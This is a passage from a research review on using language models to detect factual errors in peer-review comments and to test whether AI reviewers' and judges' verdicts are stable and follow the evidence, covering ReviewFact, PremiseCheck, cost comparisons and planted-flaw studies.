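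For its 2026 conference, ICLR used software to find references to papers that don't exist, and rejected submissions that contained them. The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English. At least three people therefore checked every paper with flagged references, and authors could appeal. Deciding whether a criticism of a paper is fair is much harder than looking up a reference, so a filter for review statements would probably need at least as much human checking if its flags carried penalties.

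## Finding factual errors in review comments (ReviewFact and PremiseCheck, 2026)

The ICLR system rarely gave reviewers feedback about misreading a paper, and the earlier datasets either mix misreadings with other faults or define misreadings differently. Song and colleagues built ReviewFact to test only how well judge models detect factual errors. It contains 9,267 review statements, which they call comments, on 217 papers. They also developed PremiseCheck, a cheaper way to check the comments.

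### One definition for three datasets

In ReviewFact, a comment contains a factual error if the reviewer misread the paper, overlooked something in it, misstated its content or asserted something with no basis in it. A harsh or trivial criticism doesn't count as an error if its claims about the paper are true.

Song and colleagues converted experts' verdicts from ReviewCritique, ReviewScore and PeerReview Bench, and collected no new comments. In PeerReview Bench, 45 scientists judged comments on papers from Nature-family journals.

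| Field (source) | Comments | Factual errors | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing (ReviewCritique) | 6,466 | 308 (4.8%) | Other kinds of deficiency; mere summaries and praise; comments under four words |
| Machine learning (ReviewScore) | 216 | 46 (21%) | Questions; claims without reasons; arguments whose lowest premise score is exactly 3 |
| Natural science (PeerReview Bench) | 2,585 | 65 (2.5%) | Comments that experts rejected for poor judgement or for unclear reasons |

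These exclusions make the labels cleaner but the test less like a real review, which can also contain unsupported and unreasonable criticism. They also remove most of the cases that the 2024 models failed on. ReviewCritique's human-written reviews contained 41 inaccurate summaries, and ReviewFact keeps only six errors of that type.

For the natural science comments, GPT-5.5 read each expert's reason for rejecting a comment and decided whether the error was factual. GPT-5.5 is also the main judge in the study, so two of the researchers checked its labels by labelling 178 rejected comments themselves, without seeing its answers. Kappa was 0.70 between the two researchers, and 0.76 and 0.77 between each of them and GPT-5.5, so the model's labels look about as good as theirs. But one researcher found 65 factual errors and the other 53, with only 47 in common.

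### What an AUROC of 63% means

For holistic judgement, Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the paper and a single comment, and asked it for the probability that the comment's main criticism was factually correct. Its AUROC was 63.2% on the natural language processing (NLP) reviews, 66.9% on the machine learning reviews and 67.8% on the natural science reviews.

Given one false and one sound comment picked at random from the NLP reviews, GPT-5.5 would rate the false one as less likely to be correct about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

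Ranking comments by length seems to identify errors better than GPT-5.5 does with access to the whole paper. Longer comments in these reviews are more often wrong, perhaps because they assert more, and Song and colleagues tested whether the models were merely relying on length. Combining PremiseCheck's ranking with a ranking by length gave an AUROC of 70.2%, which was 3.3 points higher than length alone, so length alone must reach about 67%.

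GPT-5.5's scores reflect more than comment length. Among comments of similar length, its AUROC was still between 61% and 67%, and combining its scores with length gave an AUROC of 71.9%. But an AUROC in the sixties on the NLP reviews is a weak result for a judge model.

Newer models have not improved on it so far. Song and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced in June as its flagship (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). It scored 61.0% on the NLP reviews at the same reasoning setting as GPT-5.5. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna scored 52.7%, and Claude Haiku 5.5, which ran without reasoning, scored 47.4%. Song and colleagues did not test GPT-6.

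### Reasoning before the verdict

GPT-5.5 can write hidden reasoning before it answers, and the user can set how much. These are its AUROC scores, in percent, when it judged one comment at a time.

| Reasoning | NLP | Machine learning | Natural science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 63.2 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Low | 61.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 |
| None | 49.3 | 66.5 | 63.7 |

Without reasoning, the model's performance drops to chance on the NLP reviews but barely changes on the machine learning reviews. This may be because the machine learning comments all give reasons for their claims and have a median length of 48 words, compared with 17 for the NLP comments, so the model has to infer less of what the reviewer meant. But the machine learning set contains only 46 errors, so this comparison could easily miss a real effect of several points.

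Studies of other judging tasks also find uneven effects of reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that reasoning helps when a judge must verify steps explicitly and is largely redundant when surface cues reveal the answer. The effect also varies by model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), more reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the reference grades from 72% to 84%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 84% with four times as much reasoning. Turning reasoning off would still be a bad default for short comments judged one at a time.

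### Splitting a comment before anyone reads the paper

GPT-5.5 has to process the whole paper for every comment. PremiseCheck instead uses a decision model for that step, which takes a text and a question and returns a probability without generating text. Song and colleagues mainly used Jev, a commercial decision model that costs $0.042 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-5.5.

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 37 datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. On the dataset for judging whether a document supports a claim, its balanced accuracy was 78.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Jev does badly on whole review comments, with an AUROC of 49.9% on the NLP reviews. On 452 single premises from ReviewScore, however, it scored 83.8%, compared with 81.2% for GPT-5.5. PremiseCheck therefore uses a language model to split the comment into premises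 and Jev to check them.

One real comment complained that a paper's motivation was unclear. The expert had labelled the comment an error because the authors do state their motivation. PremiseCheck handled it in four steps.

1. **Decompose.** GPT-5.5 received the comment but not the paper, and rewrote it as two premises. The second was that the paper does not make its motivation clear. The instructions allow up to six premises, including anything a question presupposes, and forbid adding facts that the reviewer did not assert or imply.
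2. **Route.** Jev received each premise without the paper and estimated whether the paper alone could settle it. A premise below 50% counts as general knowledge. The premise about motivation went to the paper.
3. **Verify.** Jev read the paper and gave the second premise a 4% probability of being true according to it.
4. **Aggregate.** The comment's score is the lowest premise score, here 4%. In symbols, score = min(p₁, …, pₖ), where pᵢ is the probability of premise i.

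GPT-5.5 gave the same comment a holistic probability of 15%, so both methods caught it. Splitting a comment into its premises made more difference for one that implied a paper had not tested models such as OPT and GPT-3. Jev gave that whole comment 62% but gave one of its premises 7%.

Routing prevents a reviewer's true premise, such as "method Y is a standard baseline", from being rejected just because the paper never mentions it. In a test on machine learning premises, checking all of them against the paper lowered AUROC from 61.8% to 58.8%.

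Taking the lowest premise score works like ReviewScore's logical conjunction. Averaging the scores instead lowered AUROC to 59.4%. But the minimum is as sensitive as the conjunction to a single misjudged premise, and a comment has 3.3 premises on average, so the verifier must be accurate. When Song and colleagues replaced Jev with MiniCheck-7B, a small fact-checking model, AUROC fell from 63.0% to 54.0%. MiniCheck-7B gave a probability below 30% to 25.5% of the premises that did not claim an omission, while Jev did so for 11.2%. If such scores were independent, about 59% of comments with three of these premises would get at least one low score from MiniCheck-7B, compared with 30% from Jev.

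### Accuracy and cost

The table gives AUROC in percent, with cost in brackets as a percentage of GPT-5.5's cost at medium reasoning. The cascade scores every comment with Jev, then sends the most suspicious 70% to GPT-5.5.

| Method | NLP | Machine learning | Natural science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 63.2 (100) | 66.9 (100) | 67.8 (100) |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 53.7 (10) | 58.7 (14) | 61.4 (14) |
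| Jev | 49.9 (2) | 61.2 (2) | 58.7 (2) |
| Cascade | 59.1 (74) | 65.7 (76) | 66.7 (69) |
| PremiseCheck, medium reasoning | 63.0 (51) | 68.7 (47) | 67.5 (47) |
| PremiseCheck, no reasoning | 63.1 (25) | 63.7 (20) | 66.0 (22) |

For PremiseCheck, "reasoning" refers to reasoning by the model that writes the premises. On the NLP reviews, PremiseCheck matches GPT-5.5 without this reasoning, at a quarter of the cost and in 45% of the time.

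PremiseCheck's match with GPT-5.5 is well established only on the NLP reviews. On the other two sets, the 95% intervals for the difference between them run from about −9 to +12 points and from −9 to +8. Song and colleagues also adapted the method to each field. On the machine learning reviews, PremiseCheck scored 68.7% with the adapted prompt and 60.8% with the NLP prompt. If they chose the adapted prompts by their scores on the same comments, the results for those fields are probably somewhat inflated.

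Decomposition did not make GPT-5.5 a better judge. When GPT-5.5 checked the premises in place of Jev, AUROC was 62.7%, about the same as its holistic 63.2%, and the whole procedure cost three times as much. ReviewScore had left open whether splitting an argument improves verdicts when the labels stay the same. On these comments, it did so only for the cheaper model, which reached the level of the expensive one.

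PremiseCheck is also a poor choice for finding errors of judgement. On ReviewScore's overall ratings, which also count unreasonable or unimportant criticisms as errors, its AUROC was 59.9%, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5.5 judging whole comments. Only 16 comments in that test were errors, but the result is plausible because a criticism can be unreasonable even when all its premises are true.

GPT-5.5 costs 2.2 cents per comment, and the cheapest version of PremiseCheck in the table costs half a cent. At about 16 comments per review, checking all 76,139 reviews from ICLR 2026 would cost around $26,000 with GPT-5.5 and $6,500 with PremiseCheck. A conference of that size could probably afford either, so accuracy seems a more pressing problem than cost.

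### Support and contradiction

Jev can answer several questions about the same text with almost no extra computation. Song and colleagues wrote 16 phrasings of the verification question and averaged the answers. Eight test whether the paper supports the premise ("The proposition accurately describes the paper"), and eight test whether the paper contradicts it ("The proposition conflicts with the content of the paper").

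| Phrasings | AUROC on the NLP reviews |
|---|---|
| One supporting question | 63.1% |
| Eight supporting questions | 63.0% |
| Eight contradiction questions | 67.6% |
| All sixteen | 65.7% |

Averaging over wordings of the same question gave no improvement. This is a little surprising, since *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that the calibration of decision models shifts with a question's wording, which averaging might be expected to smooth out. The gain came entirely from asking whether the paper contradicts a comment's premise. If the paper never mentions the subject of the premise, asking whether the paper supports it yields a low probability and makes the comment look false, whereas asking about contradiction yields a low score only when the paper contains conflicting evidence.

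The natural science reviews show the same pattern, with 63.3% for a supporting question and 67.5% for a contradiction question. Song and colleagues kept all 16 phrasings in their later NLP tests because they had no separate data for choosing the best ones. Picking only the eight contradiction questions because they look better in these results would exaggerate the method's accuracy.

The definition of a factual error includes assertions with no basis in the paper, so it is broader than contradiction. The NLP reviews contain eight such errors, and PremiseCheck's AUROC on them was 78.4% with one supporting question but 61.4% with all 16 phrasings. Eight cases are too few to be conclusive, but a tool that asked only about contradictions could plausibly miss these errors.

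### Checking a whole review at once

A tool that responds while a reviewer is writing has to judge comments one by one. An area chair has the finished review, so a model can check all the comments in a single call, as in the original ReviewCritique experiment. The table compares the two methods on the NLP reviews, again with relative cost in brackets.

| Method | One comment at a time | Whole review |
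|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 63.2 (100) | 64.9 (20) |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 49.3 (50) | 67.8 (8) |
| PremiseCheck, no reasoning, 16 phrasings | 65.7 (25) | 69.0 (20) |

GPT-5.5 without reasoning rose from chance on single comments to 67.8% when it saw the surrounding comments, which is above its score with reasoning. Its failure on single comments therefore can't be due to needing reasoning to recognise a factual error. The surrounding comments probably help it interpret a short sentence, and they also let it compare comments. It might partly be learning which comments make substantial claims. Longer comments are more often wrong, so it would be useful to measure the gain among comments of similar length.

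Batching usually helps less than this. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging criteria together reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had small open models grade 2,000 items in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions on two of their tasks, while AUROC stayed within about three points of its value when items were graded one at a time. Their items were unrelated, whereas comments in one review share a paper and an author. Still, their result suggests that a good AUROC for batched comments doesn't mean each comment would get the same verdict in a different batch.

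Song and colleagues got their best result, an AUROC of 71.5% at 28% of the reference cost, by converting the scores from the two batched methods to percentile ranks and averaging them. The two methods' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.56, so each method ranked some errors as suspicious that the other did not.

### Reading three flags per paper

Song and colleagues also simulated a tool that shows an area chair the three most suspicious comments on each NLP paper. When a paper's reviews contained at least one factual error, the three comments chosen by batched PremiseCheck included an error 40% of the time, compared with 29% for batched GPT-5.5. Three random comments would include an error for roughly 15% of papers, because about one comment in twenty is wrong.

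The gap between the methods is larger than their AUROC scores suggest, because AUROC depends on the whole ranking and the area chair reads only the top. Suppose a paper has ten comments, two of them false. One judge ranks the false comments first and eighth, and another ranks them fourth and fifth. Both judges rank the false comment above the true one in 10 of the 16 possible pairs, an AUROC of 62.5%. An area chair who reads the top three comments finds one false comment with the first judge and none with the second.

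Among the 5% of comments rated most suspicious, PremiseCheck's flags were right two to three times as often as random ones, while GPT-5.5's were little better than random. At a base rate of 4.8%, roughly 10% to 14% of PremiseCheck's flags would be correct. Under the invented costs used for the ICLR trial, flags this accurate are worth having if readers dismiss every false one, but not if they accept one in twenty of the false ones.

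PremiseCheck makes dismissal easier because it shows the premise that Jev rated lowest with each flag. In one machine learning review, that premise was that the paper didn't summarize its takeaways, but the authors had replied that every experiment section ended with a summary. The simulation involved no readers, however. It counts an error as found whenever the error is among the three flags, but a real area chair might read the flagged comment and still believe the reviewer.

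### Failures and doubtful labels

Three annotators examined 164 of PremiseCheck's failures and traced each to the earliest step that explained it. The failures were either false alarms, meaning sound comments that PremiseCheck rated among the most suspicious tenth, or misses, meaning factual errors that it rated less suspicious than the median comment. The table covers the 100 failures from the NLP reviews.

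| Source of the failure | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 58% | 18% |
| Routing | 14% | 4% |
| Verification | 14% | 36% |
| Taking the minimum | 4% | 2% |
| The expert label | 10% | 40% |

Decomposition often caused false alarms by adding to what the reviewer had said or changing what the comment was about. In one case, a reviewer apparently described evidence from another paper. GPT-5.5, which could not see either paper, rewrote "paper" as "the paper", and Jev correctly found that the paper under review contained no such evidence. Verification also failed on claims about where something appeared in a paper. A reviewer wrote that a paper's first section did not cite CLIP, an image and text model, and the authors agreed and added the citation. Jev gave the premise a 4% chance of being true, probably because the paper cited CLIP in Section 4.

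The annotators attributed 20 of the 50 sampled misses to questionable labels, so PremiseCheck may have been right to pass those comments. Holistic GPT-5.5 also passed 12 of the 20, which is consistent with the labels being wrong, but the two models could also have overlooked the same errors. The annotators could see PremiseCheck's premises and scores, which may have made them more likely to accept its verdicts. Their agreement on the source of a failure was moderate (kappa = 0.45).

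A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a third of the 308 errors fell among the misses and 40% of those had wrong labels, about 41 labels would be wrong, or 13% of all the errors. A perfect judge would rank the real errors above every sound comment but could do no better than chance on the mislabelled ones. With x as the share of error labels that are wrong,

highest possible AUROC = (1 − x) + x/2 = 1 − x/2

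For x = 13% this is about 93%. A perfect judge could still reach 80% even if 40% of all the error labels were wrong, which is unlikely because the annotators rechecked only the errors that PremiseCheck had missed. Doubtful labels lower the highest possible score, but they can't explain why the best system reaches only 71.5%.

The 41 doubtful errors distort the measured scores. AUROC is the share of sound comments that look less suspicious than an error, averaged over all errors. If the doubtful errors averaged 25% on this measure, removing them would raise PremiseCheck's AUROC from 63% to about 69%. This correction favors PremiseCheck, because rechecking only a system's failures can raise its score but not lower it. A fair audit would also recheck the errors the system caught and the comments it correctly passed.

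Similar audits of other benchmarks have found many bad labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) rechecked 26 answers from HaluEval, a test of whether an answer contains invented facts. Jev and GPT-6 had both disagreed with the labels on these answers, and people sided with the models on 24 of them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) describes how later benchmarks copy such errors unchanged from their sources. ReviewFact could have the same problem because most of its labels come directly from ReviewCritique.

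### Labels from authors and from planted errors

Other groups have obtained labels without asking experts to judge each comment, but these labels have their own problems. *Peerispect* (Ghorbanpour, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2026) extracts factual claims from a review, retrieves the most relevant passages of the paper and highlights them for the user, and asks a language model whether they support each claim. Its best accuracy was 90.5% on 500 claims taken from papers, but 28.7% on 150 claims from real reviews, with four possible verdicts.

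The labels for those 150 claims came from the authors' responses, which Du and colleagues had rejected as a source for ReviewCritique. For example, a claim counted as supported if the authors agreed with it. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, suggests that the source of the labels matters a great deal. It labelled 800 claims twice, once from the discussion with the authors and once from the paper alone. The two sets of labels agreed on only 175 claims, or 22%, when about 20% would be expected by chance given how often each label was used.

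On a hand-labelled set of 300 of these claims, no model with access to the full paper exceeded 38% accuracy. Answering "partially supported" every time would score 36%. The low scores are probably due more to the labels than to the models, because an author's reply and the text of a paper often answer different questions.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert false statements into human-written reviews, then trained a detector on the altered reviews. On these planted errors, the detector reached a sentence-level F1 of 91%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.2 without such training. On 1,161 unaltered NeurIPS reviews, it caught all 20 errors that annotators had found, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector raised about 250 false alarms.

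The perfect recall depends on the annotators having found every error. They found fewer than two errors per hundred reviews, while ReviewFact has about forty times that rate, with 278 factual errors from the 380 human-written reviews in ReviewCritique. Different definitions could explain some of the gap, but the annotators probably also missed many errors. Some of the detector's false alarms may therefore have been correct, and it may have missed errors that the annotators also missed.

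## Whether verdicts are stable and follow the evidence (repeated runs, score hints and altered papers)

Precision and AUROC summarize performance over hundreds or thousands of statements, but an area chair reads one verdict at a time, and a single verdict can be unreliable in two ways. The judge may be inconsistent, changing its verdict when nothing relevant has changed, such as when the same prompt is run again. It may also be unfaithful, which means that its verdict does not depend on the evidence in the paper, or on the reasons it gives.

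Suppose a reviewer of the invented spam filter paper writes, "The paper has no ablation." An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributed. The reviewer's statement is false, because Table 4 gives the filter's accuracy without its check of the sender's number.

To test consistency, a researcher would run the judge several times on the same paper, and perhaps reword the statement as "There is no ablation study." The verdict should stay the same. To test faithfulness, the researcher would delete Table 4 and every mention of it. The statement would then be true, so the verdict should change. Over five runs on each version, three judges might respond as follows.

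| Judge | Verdicts with the ablation in the paper | Verdicts after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | False five times | True five times |
| Inconsistent | False three times, true twice | True three times, false twice |
| Consistent but unfaithful | False five times | False five times |

The last judge would pass any consistency test, even though it may treat every complaint about a missing ablation as wrong. The faithfulness test also needs a control, because an inconsistent judge can change its verdict by chance. The researcher could delete an unrelated table and check that this changes fewer verdicts than deleting the ablation does.

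A judge's reasons also need testing, for example by removing the evidence it cites. If the judge writes "False: Table 4 contains an ablation", deleting Table 4 should change the verdict. If it still answers "false" and now cites a table of running times, its original explanation probably didn't produce the verdict.

Most experiments on these failures have tested reviewer models, not judge models. Their methods would also work for judges, but many of their numbers would not apply.

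### Repeated runs

In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland published a study of nearly 14,000 machine-written reviews of 200 ICLR papers. Each model reviewed each paper ten times under identical conditions, according to *56.5% Score Drift*, a news article about the study (Voss, 2026). The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave all ten reviews the same score for 56.5% of papers. For GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, the figure was in the low thirties. Scores differed little between runs, with all ten staying within one point of each other for at least 91.5% of papers.

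Voss describes a reviewer who gives a paper a 6 one week and a 7 the next as having failed at the most basic task. But ten identical scores in a row is a strict requirement. Suppose each paper's score only varies between two neighbouring values. If every run gives the paper's usual score with the same probability q, then

q¹⁰ ≈ 0.565, so q ≈ 0.94

and any two runs agree about 90% of the time. If instead 56.5% of the papers always get the same score and the rest are coin flips, two runs agree 0.565 + 0.435 × 0.5 = 78% of the time. The true figure for GPT-6-Sol is probably somewhere between these.

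Some models are steadier. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that two ratings of the same paper differed in only 5% of cases for Jev, the decision model that PremiseCheck uses, and in 6% for Claude Sonnet. Both had to give a rating without writing a review. Jev's ratings had little room to change, however, because it rated 99% of the 150 papers as a weak accept or better, while ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions.

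Other models are much less steady. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had six models each review ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of a paper's scores was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two Gemini reviews of the same paper would differ by about 1.4 points on average.

Human reviewers are inconsistent too. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) calculates that differences between papers explain only about a third of the variation in individual ICLR 2025 reviewers' scores. That figure compares different people, though, whereas a repeated run compares a model with itself. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) compares how well humans and a model repeat their own judgements, but on another task, judging what contributed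 to a paper. Over two rounds on the same 50 papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its judgements more closely than the human annotators repeated theirs. The study notes that this doesn't make the model more accurate, because it may reproduce the same bias every time.

A judge of review statements gives a verdict on one narrow question. GPT-5 did something closer to this in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), where it answered eight questions about each of two papers on microbes and cancer. It gave 30 answers per question for each paper, or 240 per paper, and the study reports overall stability of 92.3% (443 of 480).

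GPT-5 gave the same answer every time to 11 of the 16 questions. All 37 deviating answers were to the other five, where they made up about a quarter of the answers. On several of these five, GPT-5 alternated between the answer most experts had given and the answer of a dissenting expert. If judge models behave in the same way, an area chair could run a judge several times and treat a changing verdict as a sign that the statement is open to dispute. But two papers are very little evidence for this.

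Splitting a statement into premises can make the verdict less stable. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that uses models to grade AI agents' research, raises this concern about its own grading, because a submission passes only if it meets every relevant criterion and one changed rating can reverse the result. ReviewScore combines premises by logical conjunction, so one changed premise verdict can also reverse its result. If each of four independent premises has a 95% chance of getting the same verdict on a second run, the chance that all four do is 0.95⁴, or 81%.

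Repeating a prompt is also the least demanding test of consistency. On ReviewCritique, changing only the answer format produced largely different flags. A conference sometimes has to switch to a newer version of the model, and *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tracks how machine reviews change when that happens.

### Score hints

A faithful reviewer model should score a paper on its contents, even if the prompt suggests a score. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested this on 98 health research papers that a British university was assessing internally. Two to four specialists had scored each paper from 1 to 4. Preiss and Yang gave the models each of the four scores in turn as guidance and recorded the scores the models returned.

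The final score matched the suggested one in 31.89% of cases. If the hints had no effect, the match rate would be 25%, because exactly one of the four hints would be the score the model would give anyway. So the models rarely copied a hint outright. But the correlation between suggested and final scores was 0.32, compared with about zero if the hints had no effect, so the hints did move the scores.

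The models all date from 2024, so none is current, and most are small. Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-10B have 8 and 10 billion parameters. The exception, Llama 3.1-405B, was no more resistant to hints. When Preiss and Yang gave it the specialists' own score, its accuracy rose from 64% to 84%, a gain as large as any smaller model's. They tested it with only one version of the prompt.

When a hint corrected a score that had been too low, the review from Llama 3.1-8B also generally contained more praise and less criticism than before. The text changed much less when the score stayed too low despite the hint. The paper was the same each time, so the model may have generated reasons to fit the score. But these hints were correct, so the new reviews may also have described real strengths that the earlier ones missed.

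The authors' response can give a judge model this kind of hint. Such a response, which helped Claude Sonnet 4 on ReviewScore, contains both evidence from the paper and the authors' objection. To separate the two, a researcher could delete the ablation in the ablation example and add an author response that reads, "The reviewer is mistaken, as we do include an ablation." A faithful judge would still call the reviewer's statement true.

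### Damaging a paper's logic

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, ran a faithfulness test with the kind of control described above. They made two sets of altered copies of 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing.

To make the 391 damaged copies, GPT-4o-mini first listed each paper's main findings, the conclusions behind each finding and the results behind each conclusion. It then edited the paper so that the evidence no longer supported one of the findings or conclusions. For example, it changed "outperforms text-only baselines" to "outperforms all existing models", which the experiments did not support, or lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 so that a conclusion no longer followed. The 540 neutral copies had changes such as British spelling, passive sentences, small language mistakes or a different layout.

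Dycke and Gurevych then compared the reviews of each altered copy with the review of the original. They expected reviews of damaged papers to have more remarks about soundness, a smaller share of positive remarks and lower scores. For a dozen reviewing systems, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 with simple prompts, none of the three measures changed significantly more after damage than after neutral edits.

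A null result could also mean that the test was too weak to detect an effect. To rule this out, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that was given each planted flaw. It paraphrased the review of the original paper, added one comment about the flaw and lowered the score. The gap between damaged and neutral copies was 1.70 standard deviations of the neutral effect for this reviewer and 0.13 for the best real system. The test could therefore detect a reviewer that responded to the damage.

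Some of the damage may have been too slight to deserve a response. Three postgraduate researchers checked 92 of the damaged copies and judged that 90% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness, but they agreed poorly with one another on this. The measures could also fail to register a flaw that the model did detect. If a review normally lists five weaknesses and the model replaces a minor one with the planted flaw, the number of soundness remarks and the share of praise may both stay the same, leaving only the score to show the damage.

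The neutral edits had surprisingly large effects. Dycke and Gurevych compared the points in a review of the original paper with those in a review of the neutrally edited version. The share of all distinct points that appeared in both reviews was 57% for the most consistent system and 27% for the least consistent. They had turned off random sampling for the simply prompted models, so for those models most of the change presumably came from the edits to spelling and layout. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that asking a model to rewrite a paper can significantly raise the scores AI reviewers give it.

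### Why some studies find most of the flaws and others almost none

Other researchers plant flaws in papers and check whether reviews mention them. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, put one methodological or statistical flaw into each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. The four models tested caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR submissions, and two open models that can read images caught only 12.1%. In Litvak (2026), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the systems tested caught between 30 and 71 of 100 errors in ten psychology papers.

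The choice of system alone can produce most of this range. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested several systems on the same 177 errors in astrophysics papers. Two open models tuned for reviewing machine learning papers caught at most 2.3%, Stanford's Agentic Reviewer caught 40.7%, and an agent called SKEPTHICAL caught about 71%. The tuned models caught similarly few errors in machine learning papers (1.7% and 2.8%).

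| Study | Planted errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | 145 in ICLR submissions | 12.1%, or 22.2% with an instruction to cross-check |
| Hamroun | 200 in journal articles | 17.0% to 60.5% |
| Litvak | 100 in psychology papers | 30% to 71% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | 177 in astrophysics papers | Under 3% to about 71% |

Detection also depends on the kind of error. In Alharbi's audit, the better of the two models, Pixtral-Large, caught about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with p = 0.08. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. A p-value error is visible in one sentence, while spotting a reversed trend requires comparing a sentence with a table elsewhere in the paper. SKEPTHICAL, which retrieves the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors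 in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 26.7%.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe their own reviewing system's detection as high on a benchmark of 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 papers. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to map how each paper's claims and evidence support one another, then planted contradictions at increasing distances from the main claim. The systems caught fewer of the contradictions planted further from that claim. A study that mostly alters central claims will therefore report better detection than one that alters details.

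Contradictions are probably easier to catch than many other flaws, because both conflicting passages are in the paper. When Teo and colleagues asked people to rate 50 of these contradictions, 34% did not fit well with the surrounding sentences, so a model could also detect the awkward transition without checking the science. Detecting Hamroun's field-specific flaws may have required knowledge that wasn't in the article.

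Instructions also have a large effect. In Alharbi's audit, adding a sentence to the prompt that told the models to cross-check numbers and figures raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. The models were therefore able to find some of the errors they missed when given an ordinary request for a review. Giving them the paper's figures made detection worse, although figures should help with finding errors in the text's descriptions of them.

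None of these detection rates is worth much without the rate of false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

### Do the written reasons drive the verdict?

A model can mention an error in its review without lowering the paper's score. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested how much the errors mentioned in a review affect the score. They changed five numbers in the prose of each of 60 recent papers so that the numbers contradicted the rest of the paper. Three Claude models reviewed the original and altered papers and scored each from 0 to 100, where 100 is the best.

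More than nine in ten reviews of the altered papers quoted a wrong number, but the scores fell by at most about 3 points. Nguyen and Bagci conclude that the error appears in the text of a review but is barely reflected in the score. This goes a little too far, because their count includes numbers quoted in a review's summary, where a model can repeat a false accuracy figure without flagging it as wrong. Three points may even be a fair penalty, since the correct values were still elsewhere in the paper and a human reviewer might have taken the wrong ones for typos.

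In another version of the papers, Nguyen and Bagci removed the experiments section and every table, which left the claims without their main evidence. They expected this to lower scores by at least 10 points, and planned to count a model's results in their main test only if its scores fell by that amount or more. None of the three models lowered its scores that much, so by their own rule the main test was inconclusive. Still, a score that falls by less than 10 points when most of the evidence is removed can't depend very much on that evidence.

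Other studies also contain signs that verdicts do not always follow the evidence. Human reviewers gave Alharbi's three groups of ICLR submissions average scores of 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8, but when the two models read only the text, their averages for the same groups all fell between 7.0 and 7.2. Half of those text-only reviews described figures that the models had not received, so at least some of the stated reasons had no basis in what the models read. One of Hamroun's four models recommended major revision or rejection for all 200 published articles before Hamroun had planted anything in them, so its recommendations cannot be used to judge the evidence in any of them.

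A model can also give a good reason for a verdict it would not repeat. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an experiment's original design with a version containing a planted flaw and had to choose the better one. Each pair appeared in both orders. For 529 pairs, Qwen3-235B chose the original design in one order and the flawed one in the other. When it chose the original in these pairs, it cited the planted flaw as a reason in 82% of cases.

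An area chair who saw only the correct answer would rightly have found it convincing, but nothing in the explanation showed that the verdict depended on the order. Reading a judge model's reasons can therefore help establish whether a verdict is correct, but it is a poor way to find out whether the model would reach it again.

### From reviewer models to judge models

A reviewer model has to find a flaw among thousands of sentences and then report it, whereas a judge model is given a statement that names the supposed flaw. Low detection rates such as Alharbi's 12.1% therefore don't show that judges would miss the same errors. Litvak's systems all missed the same seven errors, each a piece of information that Litvak had deleted. A judge assessing "The paper has no ablation" would be told which omission to look for. It might still fail, as GPT-5.5 often did with single criticisms on ReviewFact.

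The findings about reviewers' scores apply less well to judging statements than the findings about their reasons do. A score combines novelty, clarity, soundness and much else, so a small change after one planted error may be reasonable. A verdict on a factual statement should change whenever an edit changes whether the statement is true. For example, deleting a paper's only ablation makes it true that the paper has none. A judge that explains its verdicts could easily give sensible reasons for unstable choices, as the reviewers did.

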